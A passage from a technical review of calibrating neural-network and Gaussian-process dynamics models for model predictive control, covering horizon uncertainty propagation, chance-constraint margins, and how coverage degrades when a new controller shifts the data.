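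*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that convergence to a stable fixed point doesn't guarantee coverage after each update, and in the reactor example the first new margin fails 23% of the time. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced this kind of fixed point for predictive models, shows that it may not be the best solution. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study the harder case in which the policy changes the plant's dynamics. For strongly stable dynamics, a fixed point exists if the dynamics are not too sensitive to the policy. Unstable dynamics need a stricter condition, that the sensitivities decay backwards in time.

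### When control keeps the plant on familiar ground

Most MPC objectives penalise deviations from a setpoint, so a good controller may keep the plant in fewer states than the old one did. Suppose the old loop left 90% of a deviation after each step and the new one leaves 37%, with the same setpoint and the same noise of 0.1. The standard deviation of the state falls from 0.23 to 0.11. No state becomes more than 2.1 times as frequent, so if the errors depend only on the state, the miss rate of a 95% interval can rise from 5% to at most 11%. It will probably fall, because the states that become more frequent are in the middle of the data.

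A tighter controller reacts more strongly to each deviation, so the combinations of state and input change even when the states do not. The better it stabilises the plant, the closer the plant stays to the setpoint and the less information the new data contain about its dynamics. Lippi calls this the identifiability trap.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, show how errors survive in this way. Their controller plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. In a toy example with two possible end states, the planner starts near the better one and always goes there, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate for the other, which is far too high. The error does no harm until the system starts on the other side. In simulated robot tasks where the controller collected its own training data, the learned estimates exceeded the true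 values by 15% for a simple balancing task and by 2,159% for a running humanoid.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found that margins calibrated once worked well on one task but not on another. The first task was to hold a pendulum upright, a setting that earlier researchers had chosen to demonstrate the method. The second was a maze of 17 obstacles, where the margins covered the model error in only 67% of runs, against a target of 90%. The model error in the maze was largest close to the obstacles, which is also where the margin changes the route. No run hit an obstacle, even though coverage fell short of the target.

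The stabilising effect should therefore dominate in a plant that keeps its setpoint, has varied more widely in the past and runs far from its limits. The shift should dominate during start-up, after a change of product, or when the objective rewards running at a limit and the model's errors grow quickly near it. A constant target does not rule out the shift by itself. Even with one, the drone in the earlier ball-balancing study left its data support in about 15% of the points. The reactor that earns more by running hot combines most of the unfavourable conditions. Its objective favours temperatures near 480 K, where there are few records and the operators always cooled hard.

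## From one-step error bars to constraint margins

A plant model's error bar covers one sampling step, but the controller plans many steps ahead. The controller has to extend the error bar over its whole horizon and then convert the result into a constraint margin, the distance by which it tightens the limit. This margin can be several times too small even if the model's one-step error bars are perfectly calibrated.

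### Extending the error bar over the horizon

The method that needs the least computation feeds the mean prediction back into the network at each step and ignores the uncertainty. Small biases then add up, and the plan includes no estimate of how unreliable its last steps are.

Moment matching keeps a mean and a variance for each step. For a single state, a linearised version updates the variance by

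V(i+1) = A²V(i) + σ²(i)

where A is how strongly a change in the current state affects the next one, and σ²(i) is the model's one-step variance. The formula is fast and smooth, which suits an optimiser, but it reduces every distribution to a Gaussian. Near a runaway this can hide the danger. Suppose a cooling plan has a 90% chance of leaving the reactor at 470 K and a 10% chance of starting a runaway that takes it to 490 K. The matching Gaussian has a mean of 472 K and a standard deviation of 6 K, so it puts the chance of exceeding 485 K at 1.5% instead of 10%.

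Trajectory sampling avoids this by simulating many possible futures. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used it in PETS, a widely copied controller introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. For each candidate input sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step of the horizon, it draws each particle's next state from the Gaussian that one of five ensemble members predicts. It then averages the reward over the particles and concentrates its search around the best sequences.

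Twenty particles were enough to estimate an average reward but are too few to detect a small risk reliably. If a plan has a 5% chance of crossing a limit, 20 independent particles all stay below it 36% of the time.

A scenario tree replaces the random particles with a few chosen branches, as in the multi-stage controller for the crystallizer. Bao, Abbas and Mohammadpour Velni (2023), in *A Learning- and Scenario-based MPC Design for Nonlinear Systems in LPV Framework*, generate the branches from a Bayesian neural network. They sort sampled models into clusters, use one branch per cluster, and choose the branch probabilities to match the first four moments of the samples. Earlier work placed the branches at the mean prediction and at fixed multiples of the standard deviation on either side. The controller must respect the limits on every branch. Three branches at each of ten steps would give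 59,049 paths, so practical trees stop branching early.

### A new ensemble member at every step or the same one throughout

Chua and colleagues describe two versions of trajectory sampling. TS1 draws a random ensemble member for each particle at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout, the simulated run from the current state to the end of the horizon.

TS∞ treats each member as one hypothesis about the plant's physical laws, which are fixed but not known exactly. It also separates aleatoric uncertainty, the variance among particles with the same member, from epistemic uncertainty, the variance between the members' averages. TS1 mixes the two but keeps the particles from splitting into one group per member.

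The choice has a large effect on the predicted spread. Take an integrating state, which keeps whatever is added to it, such as the temperature of a well-insulated vessel:

x(i+1) = x(i) + bu(i) + e(i)

The model's error at each step has a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the total error after ten steps has a standard deviation of √10 σ ≈ 3.2σ. If the same error recurs at every step, the total is ten times that error, and its standard deviation is 10σ.

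For a plant that keeps a fraction a of each deviation, the two factors after N steps are √((1 − a²ᴺ)/(1 − a²)) and (1 − aᴺ)/(1 − a). After ten steps they are:

| Fraction of a deviation left after one step | Independent errors | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2σ | 2.0σ |
| 0.95 | 2.6σ | 8.0σ |
| 1 (integrating) | 3.2σ | 10σ |
| 1.05 (unstable) | 4.0σ | 12.6σ |

A plant that quickly forgets its past is not very sensitive to the choice. Slow and unstable plants are.

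Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, using 20,000 simulated trajectories of a system with a = 0.95. An unknown but constant offset spread the trajectories much more widely than an offset redrawn at every step, although the two have the same distribution at any single step. The usual variance formula for moment matching has the same flaw as TS1, because it adds σ² at each step as if the error were new. Hewing and colleagues correct it by including the covariances between errors at different steps, which makes the computation grow with the square of the horizon instead of linearly. The correction was almost exact for a constant offset, but inaccurate when the unknown was the factor a itself.

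A one-step calibration test cannot detect whether errors persist from one step to the next. Suppose a model's temperature predictions are too low in some operating regions and too high in others, but the errors across all records have the stated standard deviation. The one-step error bars pass the test, but a ten-step plan may stay within one region, where all ten errors have the same sign. *SJEPA* (2026) therefore recommends testing one-step and multi-step calibration separately. It also recommends drawing one model for the whole rollout and redrawing only the noise at each step.

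Other researchers have reported the opposite fault in TS1. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) both find that its rollouts spread too widely. The two criticisms are compatible because they compare TS1 with different things. Give the integrating state process noise with a standard deviation of 1 K per step and an unknown constant offset with a standard deviation of 1 K. After ten steps:

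- repeated runs of the real plant would differ from each other by 3.2 K, since the offset is the same in all of them,
- TS1 predicts a spread of 4.5 K,
- the engineer's actual uncertainty about where the plant will be is 10.5 K.

TS1's predictive spread is too wide for simulating data that resemble the plant, which is the purpose in those two papers, but too narrow for a safety margin.

### What happens when every member starts from the mean

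Some implementations accumulate even less uncertainty than TS1 because they average the members' predictions at each step and feed the mean back to all of them. The members then start every step from the same state, so their disagreement never builds up. For the integrating state with a persistent error, the predicted standard deviation after ten steps would still be σ, while the true one is 10σ.

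Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this in published software that trains walking policies for a four-legged robot inside a learned model. The model has five prediction heads on a shared network. With the released method, the true state after 100 steps fell within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, compared with the 68% expected from a calibrated Gaussian. The 4.6% rose to 33% when Singh let each head continue from its own predictions.

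The remaining gap has other causes. The error already exceeded the spread after one step, and because the heads share a network, their disagreement can reflect only the information that network passes to them. The spread still ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. The test used recorded commands for one simulated robot with one gait, so these failures arose before a new policy changed the distribution.

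One-step tests can also mislead engineers about accuracy. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh removed 30% of the weights from models of the same kind. At one step, the pruned models kept 90% of their advantage over a forecast of no change, but only 39% at 100 steps.

Keeping the members separate helps calibration but does not guarantee it. *HopCast* (2025) found trajectory sampling better calibrated on average than feeding back the mean or matching moments, but in some cases the ensemble's uncertainty stopped growing while the model was still overconfident. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that in models that predict a compressed internal state, the members' disagreement can stop tracking the accumulated error during long rollouts. Five members, each kept for a whole rollout, represent only five possible persistent errors, however many particles are used.

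In Chua and colleagues' experiments, the choice of propagation method had less effect on rewards than including both kinds of uncertainty in the model. But those simulated tasks were scored on average performance, so they did not test whether a stated 5% risk was really 5%.

Another option is to avoid feeding predictions back. *Machine learning multi-step-ahead modelling with uncertainty assessment* (Costa, Rebello and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to predict product viscosity in a simulated polystyrene reactor 50 steps ahead in a single pass. The network's uncertainty was much smaller than that of one-step networks run 50 times, and it needed over 80% less computing time. The comparison covered the error bars' width but not their coverage, so it doesn't show that the narrower ones were the right size.

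### Turning the spread into a margin

A hard limit makes no sense for a Gaussian prediction, which gives every temperature some probability. The controller therefore uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation:

P(T(i) ≤ 480 K) ≥ 0.95

For a Gaussian with mean T̂(i) and standard deviation σ(i), this is equivalent to

T̂(i) + 1.645σ(i) ≤ 480 K

because 95% of a Gaussian lies below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. The optimiser now has an ordinary constraint on the mean prediction, with a margin of 1.645σ. If σ is 1 K, the predicted temperature may rise to 478.4 K.

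If the true standard deviation is 2 K, the limit is only 1.645/2 = 0.82 true standard deviations above the prediction, and the reactor exceeds it 20.5% of the time instead of 5%. A bias can raise the violation rate even more, to 26% if the standard deviation is right but the mean prediction is 1 K too low. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 K, the violation rate is only 0.05%, but the plant runs about 0.8 K colder than it needs to. These rates apply when the plan reaches the tightened limit, as it will if running hotter is more profitable.

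The propagation method can distort the margin more than a factor of two in σ. Take the insulated vessel again, with a one-step error of 0.2 K that persists over a ten-step plan:

| Method | Stated standard deviation at step 10 | Margin | True chance of exceeding the limit at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fed back to all members | 0.20 K | 0.33 K | 43% |
| New member at every step | 0.63 K | 1.04 K | 30% |
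| Same member throughout | 2.00 K | 3.29 K | 5% |

The one-step error bar is the same in all three rows, and it is correct.

The last column assumes that the controller carries out its plan without taking new measurements. Because MPC replans after every measurement, the real violation rate may be much lower. If the cooling acts within a step or two, the margins for the first steps matter most, and the methods differ little there. If it acts slowly, the margins for the later steps matter too.

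### A limit that must hold at every step

A plan with a 5% risk of violating a constraint at each step can have a much higher risk of at least one violation overall. Over ten steps, that overall risk is 5% if the violations always occur together, about 40% if they are independent, and 50% if no two ever occur together. Wang and colleagues impose their constraint at each step separately, while Bao and colleagues define safety by the probability that all steps satisfy the limits.

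In all these cases, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at the individual steps (the union bound). To keep the total below 5% over ten steps, the controller can allow 0.5% at each, which raises the margin from 1.645σ to 2.576σ. When errors persist, violations tend to occur together, so this margin is larger than necessary.

The smaller the allowed risk, the more the margin depends on σ being right. The table shows what happens when the true standard deviation is twice the stated one:

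| Horizon with a total risk of 5% | Allowed risk per step | Margin | Actual risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5% | 1.645σ | 20.5% |
| 10 steps | 0.5% | 2.576σ | 9.9% |
| 100 steps | 0.05% | 3.291σ | 5.0% |

The larger margins reduce the actual risk, but it is still four times the allowed risk in the first row and a hundred times in the last. The margins also rely on the far tail of the Gaussian, which few engineers have enough data to check. Conformal prediction doesn't assume a Gaussian, but an allowed risk of 0.5% requires at least 199 held-out errors. If the method uses separate regions, as Wang and colleagues' does, it needs at least that many in each region.

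### The calibrated-model assumption

Much of the theory of safe learning control avoids these problems by assuming a stronger form of calibration. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, gave an early statement of it. Let μ_n and σ_n be the model's mean prediction and epistemic standard deviation after n measurements. For a single state, the assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

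|f(x, u) − μ_n(x, u)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u) for all x, u and n

where f is the true dynamics and β_n is a scaling factor. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, use the same condition to analyse exploration.

This condition has to hold at every state and input at once, so it remains true wherever the controller takes the plant. Quantile calibration, by contrast, concerns averages over a distribution. The reactor model with 95% coverage on the records and 57% near the limit was calibrated on average at the 95% level, but its intervals could not satisfy this condition. The condition does not require sharp predictions, since a model with enormous error bars everywhere satisfies it.

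The condition also handles persistent errors. The controller accepts a plan only if it is safe under every model that stays within βσ of the mean prediction, including models that are wrong in the same direction at every step. Curi and colleagues point out that their algorithm, which searches the same set of models for the most favourable one, needs calibrated predictions for only one step. Requiring safety under every model makes the margin conservative. For the integrating state, the margin after ten steps is 10βσ, or 20σ with β = 2, compared with 16σ for a persistent Gaussian error and 5σ for independent errors.

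### Proved for Gaussian processes, assumed for neural networks

For Gaussian processes, the condition follows from an assumption about the plant. The kernel, the function that sets how strongly a Gaussian process correlates two points, defines a space of functions with a norm that measures how rough each one is. If the norm of the unknown part of the dynamics is at most B and the measurement noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the condition holds with

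β_n = B + 4s√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))

as Berkenkamp and colleagues explain. Here γ_n is the most information that the measurements could provide about the function. With B = 2, s = 0.1, γ_n = 20 and δ = 0.05, in normalised units, β_n is about 4.

The engineer must know a suitable kernel and the bound B, and data from the familiar part of the operating range cannot confirm that either is valid elsewhere. The resulting intervals are also wide. In their own pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 instead of using the formula, so the intervals hold with high probability at each state but not at all states jointly.

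Recent work still relies on results of this kind. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar formula and proves that, among enough functions drawn from the Gaussian process, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics everywhere. No such result covers the five members of a neural ensemble. The safety theorem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes that the models are calibrated and that the state distribution has negligible skewness. A plan with a 10% chance of runaway would violate the skewness assumption.

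For neural networks, the condition usually remains an assumption. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that networks are not calibrated in general, but write that recalibration can make them satisfy the condition. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) argues that recalibration works very well in practice. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) proves its results for Gaussian processes and extends them to Bayesian neural networks only if the networks are well calibrated. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) calls the assumption "very common in literature" and adds that engineers can recalibrate a network's one-step predictions.

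All four papers refer to the recalibration method of Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, or to recalibration in general. That method's guarantee covers only averages over one fixed distribution, so it does not bound the error at every state and input. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* improved the rewards of the PETS controller by recalibrating each one-step prediction, but better rewards are not evidence for such a bound.

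### What fails without it

If the true dynamics lie outside the set of models that the controller considers, the proof no longer applies, and a plan that is safe for every model in the set may still be unsafe for the plant. In the earlier example, five ensemble members agreed on a wrong temperature, with a spread of 0.22 K and an error of 5.9 K. With β = 2, the interval would extend only 0.44 K either side of the mean, and including the true temperature would require a β of 27. That β would widen the error bars by the same factor at states where the model is accurate, forcing the reactor to run far below its limit.

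A large β also loosens the theoretical bound on lost performance. Ganguly and colleagues' bound contains β raised to the power of the horizon, so doubling β multiplies the bound by 1,024 for a ten-step horizon.

If the predicted uncertainty is almost zero where the model is wrong, no practical value of β makes the margin large enough. Chua and colleagues noticed that the variance output of their networks could take any value at unfamiliar states, and occasionally collapsed towards zero or exploded. They therefore limited it to the range it had taken on the training data. This prevents a collapse, but it also stops the predicted noise from rising above its highest training value, however unfamiliar the state. Any further increase in uncertainty has to come from disagreement between the ensemble members.

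*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) requires a neural ensemble to have negligible bias and reliable noise estimates only inside a "certain set" of states and inputs. This weaker assumption is easier to believe than a bound over the whole operating range, provided the controller can recognise when it is about to leave the set. If it judges this by ensemble disagreement, states where all the members make the same mistake will appear to be inside it.

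## Experiments comparing calibrated and experienced errors

A direct test would score the error bars of one deep ensemble or Bayesian neural network on held-out records, let MPC run the plant with that model, and then score the same error bars again. The closest experiments each lack part of this. In their oil-spill study, Casado-Pérez and colleagues scored an ensemble and a dropout network both offline and in the loop, but their planners decide where to measure and do not move a plant. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, tested margins calibrated with one controller on others, but their model is neither an ensemble nor Bayesian. Mittal and Gupta changed the frequencies in recorded data and ran no new controller. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same World, Different Knowledge*, and *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive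 Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* used single neural networks without error bars in MPC. Only the oil-spill study tests ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks directly, and the other results apply to them by analogy.

### An ensemble on data that its planner chose

Casado-Pérez and colleagues simulated 2,000 oil spills on a 100 × 100 grid, trained their models on 1,600 and kept 400 for testing. An image network received the cells that the vessels had measured and predicted the oil cover of all the others, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a variance for each cell. Three models used this network: an ensemble of five, Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes, and evidential deep learning (EDL), in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over both the mean and the variance of each prediction. A Gaussian process was the baseline.

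In the training and test data, the vessels followed random paths. In the missions, each model was run with each of five planners on the same 60 new spills. The ε-greedy planner ignores uncertainty and moves mostly at random. The uncertainty-greedy planner goes to the most uncertain cell within reach, and the value-greedy planner weights the uncertainty by the predicted amount of oil. Orienteering and tree search look several moves ahead for paths that collect as much uncertainty as possible. The table gives the uncertainty calibration error (UCE, ×10⁻³).

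| | Deep ensemble | Dropout | Gaussian process | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test spills, random paths | 8.1 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| ε-greedy missions | 15.9 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty-greedy | 23.3 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Value-greedy | 24.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Orienteering | 31.6 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Tree search | 71.5 | 11.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

The ensemble's UCE doubled even with the planner that ignores uncertainty and grew almost ninefold with tree search, while dropout's UCE hardly changed. An engineer choosing between the two by offline scores would have picked the ensemble, even though it was worse in the loop under every planner.

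The reconstruction errors allow a rough check of whether the variances were too small or too large, which the UCE does not show. If every variance were too small, the UCE could not exceed the mean squared error. At the end of the tree-search missions, the ensemble's root-mean-square error averaged 0.135, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 18 × 10⁻³. The UCE was four times that, so most of it must come from cells whose variances were far too large. Yet the researchers report that the ensemble's average uncertainty fell while its error rose. Both can be true if a few cells had enormous variances and many others had variances that were too small, a pattern that no single multiplier could correct. Chua and colleagues had similarly seen variance outputs collapse or explode at unfamiliar states.

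Dropout's steady score does not indicate good calibration either. Its error under tree search averaged 0.067, or about 4.5 × 10⁻³ when squared, so a UCE of 11.5 × 10⁻³ again implies that its variances were mostly too large.

The ensemble's ranking of errors remained much more reliable than its estimates of their size. Its ranking curve deviated from the diagonal by 0.084 on the test spills and by only 0.031 to 0.067 in the missions. Because the planners rescale the uncertainty map, the wrong sizes could not affect the routes. To compare the routes alone, the researchers gave every fleet's measurements to the EDL model. With tree search, the model's error was 0.0200 using measurements from the ensemble-guided fleet and 0.0196 using those from the EDL-guided fleet. The ensemble had therefore guided the vessels to useful places but made poor estimates from their measurements. With planners that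 look only one move ahead, however, paths guided by the ensemble or by dropout led to errors 11–37% higher than paths guided by EDL.

### Transplanting the measurements

Under tree search, the ensemble's error fell to 0.074 after a fifth of the travel budget, then rose to 0.135 as the vessels collected more data. Their measurements differed from the training samples in two ways. The fleets measured 640 to 1,030 cells, compared with 82 to 570 in training, and they concentrated on the oil. When a deep model's uncertainty guided the vessels, 49–82% of the measured cells lay on the spill, compared with a median of 22% in training.

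To separate the two, Casado-Pérez and colleagues took the pattern of cells that a fleet had visited on one spill and applied it to a different spill. The number and layout of the cells stay the same, but fewer of them fall on oil. The table shows how much larger the ensemble's error was than EDL's on the same measurements.

| Fleet | Measured cells on oil, own spill → other spill | Ensemble's extra error, own spill → other spill |
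|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, tree search | 56% → 41% | 0.116 → 0.064 |
| EDL, value-greedy | 82% → 41% | 0.099 → 0.061 |
| Dropout, orienteering | 65% → 44% | 0.062 → 0.045 |
| Gaussian process, tree search | 24% → 24% | 0.042 → 0.045 |

Where the transplant reduced the concentration on oil, the extra error fell by 27–45%, with one exception among the ensemble-guided fleets. The error did not change where the concentration stayed the same. Concentration is therefore a cause, but more than half of the extra error remained. The transplanted patterns still contained more oil and far more cells than the training data, so the test does not show how the ensemble would have performed on familiar measurements. It also measured reconstruction error, not the UCE, so it explains why the errors grew but not why the variances did not grow to match.

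The remedy in this study was a different model, EDL, which had the lowest error and UCE under every planner and took 3.9 ms per prediction, compared with 16.2 ms for the ensemble. However, its split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a heuristic, because the network calculates one by dividing the other by a learned number.

A reactor controller would shift the ensemble's inputs differently than these planners do, and perhaps less. The planners seek out uncertainty, whereas a controller with constraint margins avoids it. Also, a vessel that measures a spill does not change the spill, but a controller does change the plant. The ensemble would still have to make predictions from a mix of inputs that depends on the controller and that no offline test contained.

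### Margins that held only under the old policy

Kushwaha and Biron studied the step from error bars to margins. Their Koopman model computes a list of features z from the state, including the state itself, and predicts the next features with a linear formula:

z⁺ = Az + Bu

A policy trained by reinforcement learning proposes an input. A safety filter then changes the input as little as necessary to keep the predicted state inside the limits, with a margin for model error. The margin is the 95% quantile of the model's errors on held-out episodes. The filter solves a small optimisation at every step, much like MPC with a one-step horizon.

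The researchers recorded their first data from an already trained policy with a little random noise added to its inputs. The margins covered 94–96% of the errors on fresh episodes of that policy, as intended, but far fewer on other policies trained for the same tasks. The table gives the median and the lowest coverage across policies, for models fitted to data with weak excitation (noise of 0.02–0.05) and with strong excitation (noise of 0.3). The last two rows are for simulated running robots.

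| Task | Median, weak excitation | Median, strong excitation | Lowest, weak excitation | Lowest, strong excitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a plane, hovering | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, tracking | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, tracking | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
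| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Coverage was lower when a policy's inputs differed more from those the collection policy would have applied in the same states. The rank correlation between this difference and coverage was −0.90 for the hovering quadrotor in 2D and −0.80 in 3D.

The cause can be seen in the fitted models. The collection noise was 0.02 and the overall spread in the inputs was about 0.11, so only 3% of the input variance was independent of the state, the same proportion as in the earlier one-state example where feedback hid the effect of the input. For the quadrotor in 3D, the model's estimates of how strongly each motor changes the vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so it predicted that the fourth motor pushed the vehicle down. If the four true effects are equal, as on a level quadrotor, raising all four motors together would appear 61% more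 effective than it is. The test on recorded data missed these errors because the collection policy hardly ever varied the motors in ways that would have exposed them.

Kushwaha and Biron had concluded in an earlier version of the same preprint that the calibrated margin predicts how well the filter works, but they withdrew that claim after auditing their study. At one fixed margin, coverage ranged from 0.003 to 0.95 depending on the policy.

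### Better data or wider margins

The researchers then tested three remedies separately on the hovering quadrotors, running each policy without its filter so that the filter could not affect the result.

Stronger excitation removed most of the error. With noise of 0.3, the estimated motor effects were off by 0.1% in the plane and by −25% to +12% in 3D. For the policies furthest from the collection policy, coverage rose from 0.00–0.04 to 0.18–0.96 in the plane and from 0.17–0.52 to 0.83–0.98 in 3D. The margins for the quadrotor in the plane also shrank.

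Recalibration alone, which kept the wrong model and recomputed the margins from the distant policy's own episodes, restored coverage but widened the margins by a factor of 5 to 13. The largest correction the motors could make in one step was then only 0.71 times the altitude margin in one case and 1.9 times in the other. At 0.71, the filter cannot always satisfy the margin even with the motors at full power. In the reactor, the equivalent would be a margin that has the right coverage but is so wide that maximum cooling could not keep the plant outside it.

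The third remedy, fitting the model itself to data from the distant policy, gave a coverage of 0.96 on held-out episodes of that policy. This works if the policy can run safely long enough to produce the data.

The table above slightly overstates the effect of excitation, since the revised models also treated angles differently. In one diverging episode, the yaw angle jumped by 6.15 radians as it crossed from +π to −π, and this single transition distorted the whole fit. Two repetitions with new data still gave medians between 0.88 and 0.99 on the quadrotors. The running robots remained far below 0.95, probably because the chosen features cannot represent the feet hitting the ground, however much excitation the data contain.

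For the running robots, the researchers therefore let the margin ρ adapt during training. After each step,

ρ ← ρ + γ(0.95 − c)

where c is 1 if the margin covered the latest error and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. A miss raises the margin 19 times as much as a success lowers it, so the margin settles where 95% of the errors fall inside. When the researchers kept the calibrated margin throughout instead, Walker broke its speed limit on 31.9% of steps, up from 2.4%, and HalfCheetah on 72.3%, up from 0.0%. The rule controls the average over a long run and not the risk in any one episode, and it learns from misses that have already happened.

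### When poor coverage does no harm

An error larger than the margin causes trouble only when the plant is close enough to a limit for the margin to matter. Kushwaha and Biron counted how often the plant was that close for one of the two learning algorithms. The quadrotors were near a limit on at most 3% of steps. The improved margins covered 92–96% of the errors on those steps, and the filter's safety condition failed on at most 0.1% of all steps. Walker was near its speed limit on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%. Coverage near the limit was just as good, at 97% for Walker and 95% for HalfCheetah, but the condition failed on 1.9% of steps for Walker and 4.8% for HalfCheetah. A reactor that is more profitable when run hot resembles these two robots, because its controller would keep it near the limit most of the time.

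Coverage is therefore an incomplete measure of safety, and the researchers also tested safety directly. They fixed a list of margins in advance, from eight times the calibrated value down to zero. Starting with the largest, they ran 300 new episodes with each margin and accepted it if at most eight episodes were unsafe. They stopped at the first margin that failed this test and kept the last one accepted. With this procedure, the probability of accepting a margin whose true risk exceeds 5% per episode is at most 5%, whatever the quality of the model. Each margin is tested on episodes run with that margin, which avoids the problem of a margin changing the data it was calibrated on.

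Of 80 trained policies, 68 passed, and none had more than 4.0% unsafe episodes in a further test. All 20 quadrotor policies from one learning algorithm passed with no margin at all. Walker needed two to four times its adapted margin. This cut the share of unsafe episodes from 80% to 0.1%, but the robot's reward fell from 2,546 to 318, since it was safe mainly because it moved slowly. (Eighty per cent of episodes can be unsafe when only a few per cent of steps are, because one violation is enough.)

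Hundreds of trial episodes are easy to run in simulation, but few operators would run 300 reactor batches to find out whether a margin is safe. The result also applies only to the plant as tested. In the 3D tasks, a quadrotor 5% heavier than normal broke its altitude limit in every episode, even when the filter used the simulator's own nominal physics. Better calibration would not have helped, because the motors lacked the power to compensate for the extra weight.

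### Changing only the frequencies

Kushwaha and Biron's policies changed states and inputs together, whereas Mittal and Gupta changed only how often movements of each size occurred. They used 192 recorded one-step movements of a real robot arm and a published network that predicts features of the next camera image. They ranked the movements by size and drew calibration data mostly from the small ones and test data mostly from the large ones. At the strongest setting, the largest movement was 20 times as frequent in the test data as in the calibration data. The network's errors grew with movement size (rank correlation 0.82), so the test data had larger errors by design.

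| Total variation distance | Coverage of ordinary 90% sets | Coverage after reweighting | Effective number of calibration points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The general total variation bound guarantees only 26% in the last row, so the true loss was about half what the bound allows.

Reweighting restored the coverage without changing the network. A classifier first learns to distinguish the old policy's inputs from the new policy's. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input probability h of coming from the new policy, that input is h/(1 − h) times as frequent under the new policy as under the old. The method then weights each recorded error by this ratio when it computes the 90% quantile. At a distance of 0.46, the corrected intervals were 27% wider than the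 ordinary ones.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size because a few heavily weighted errors dominate the quantile. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective number of points in the last row from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights correspond to a different policy from the one that will run.

This experiment confirms the arithmetic of a shift and its correction, which applies to any type of model. It does not show how large a shift a real controller causes. Every test movement also occurred in the calibration data, and the classifier used the same quantity that defined the shift. To apply the correction to a plant, the engineer would need inputs from the new controller before it runs. Simulating them with the learned model would add that model's errors to the weights.

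### Small changes in error under MPC

Min and colleagues compared prediction errors in an MPC loop that flew a simulated quadrotor between obstacles. The controller evaluated 512 candidate plans over a horizon of 20 steps, or one second. The researchers measured each model's median position error at the end of the horizon, once on a common set of flights and once on the flights the controller made using that model.

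| Model | Common flights | Its own flights | Successful flights out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple physics | 32.8 cm | 31.0 cm | 68 |
| Physics with a neural correction | 8.2 cm | 9.5 cm | 69 |
| Neural network alone | 6.3 cm | 7.4 cm | 69 |
| Physics with the true parameters | 2.6 cm | 2.6 cm | 69 |

The errors of both neural models were 16–17% larger on their own flights than on the common flights. If Gaussian 95% intervals had been right for the common flights and every error grew by this factor, coverage would fall to about 91%, a much smaller loss than in the Koopman study. One likely reason is that the training data came from 7,150 episodes with deliberately perturbed inputs and randomised physical properties. Closing the loop can also reduce errors. When the planner received exact distances to the obstacles, the error of the corrected physics model on its own flights fell to 7.3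 cm, below the 8.2 cm on the common ones. The common flights came from a controller with the true parameters, not from the training policy, so the comparison is between two controllers rather than between old records and new operation.

The nearly equal success rates do not prove that prediction accuracy is unimportant. Across eight configurations of models and settings, 63 of the 100 scenes always ended in success and 23 always ended in failure, so only 14 could show a difference.

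Wrong information about the input had a far larger effect. The researchers set the vehicle's mass 10% too high and its thrust 10% too low in the model, which reduced the modeled acceleration for a given command by 18%. Average success with the corrected physics model fell from 69 to 8 flights out of 100, and to 18 when both errors were reversed. In the one trained network for which they report both measures, the median prediction error was lower in the case with fewer successes (61 cm against 75 cm), so a median from recorded flights would have identified the wrong case as more dangerous. The largest errors did rank the two cases correctly.

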